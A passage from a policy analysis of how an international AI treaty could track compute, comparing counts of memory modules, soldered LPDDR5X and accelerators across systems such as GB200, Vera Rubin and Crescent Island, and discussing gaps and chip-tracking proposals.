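Some desktop workstations reportedly use SOCAMM2, and not every server with these modules does AI work. A large purchase of modules would therefore justify questions but would not prove that the buyer was building an AI cluster. Like the information from data-center suppliers that Baker and colleagues list as supplementary evidence, it could point to a hidden site but couldn't confirm what the site does.

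The module count misses soldered LPDDR5X entirely. An inspector would record no modules for a GB200 rack with 17 TB of LPDDR5X, and perhaps none for a GB300 rack. The inspector would also record none for Crescent Island, whose LPDDR5X packages sit directly on the card, or for Meta's earlier MTIA chips. Accelerators like these are the one type of machine that an HBM-only count misses entirely and that might train a model by itself, and the module count would miss them too.

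If the treaty tracked only finished modules, a company could avoid the count by buying LPDDR5X packages separately and soldering them beside the CPU, an arrangement Nvidia used with Grace. The company would need a new board design but no new kind of memory. To prevent this, the treaty would have to track the packages, which would bring back the problem that phones also use LPDDR5X.

### Counting accelerators directly

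Most published proposals would count the accelerators themselves. The table compares the results of the three additions. The totals for all memory leave out the Crescent Island server's CPU memory, which depends on the buyer.

| System | All memory declared | SOCAMM2 modules | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 30.4 TB | none | 72 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, full LPDDR5X | 74.7 TB | 288 of 192 GB | 72 |
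| Vera Rubin NVL72, halved LPDDR5X | 48.3 TB | 288 of 96 GB | 72 |
| Vera CPU Rack, recommended memory | 200 TB | 2,048 of 96 GB | none |
| Server with eight 160 GB Crescent Island cards | 1.28 TB | none | 8 |

Counting accelerators is the only one of the three options that would include Crescent Island without also including ordinary database servers. The count would have to weight each chip by its computing performance, for example its TPP, so that a Crescent Island card would count for less than a Rubin GPU. Groq's and Cerebras's processors would count on the same basis.

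Tracking chips would take much more work than a declaration about memory. Officials would have to follow each chip from the factory through packaging and sale to the place where it is installed, and then check that it stays there. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes visits to data centers to confirm that they use only approved chip models, and inspections of samples at chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible today because so few companies make them.

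Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization, that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the large data centers it identified held only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public information, so governments could find more. But a treaty body would still start without knowing where many chips are, and HBM production records could help it find only chips that use HBM and were made after monitoring began.

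An accelerator count also omits memory configurations, so it would give the same result for the full and the halved Vera Rubin rack. Adding a memory entry for each declared server would correct this with little extra work. HBM production could serve as an independent check on the number of new accelerators, which is close to its role in Scher and colleagues' draft.

This combination would still not cover the Vera CPU Rack. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to AI accelerators and leave CPUs to later research. Scher and colleagues' definition of AI chips can include other hardware that developers repurpose for AI, but it is unclear whether a CPU that runs test programs for a model would qualify. Their draft also discourages owners from placing unrelated hardware in a declared AI facility, but CPU racks that support training could count as related. The owner could also put the racks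 at another site, because sending code and test results takes far less bandwidth than exchanging gradients.

A treaty could require owners to declare every large group of CPUs, wherever it is, that exchanges data with a declared cluster. Inspectors would then have to monitor the connections that leave the cluster. Baker and colleagues propose devices that record data traffic between AI chips. These might work here too, but engineers would first have to develop them or find existing ones that both sides trust.
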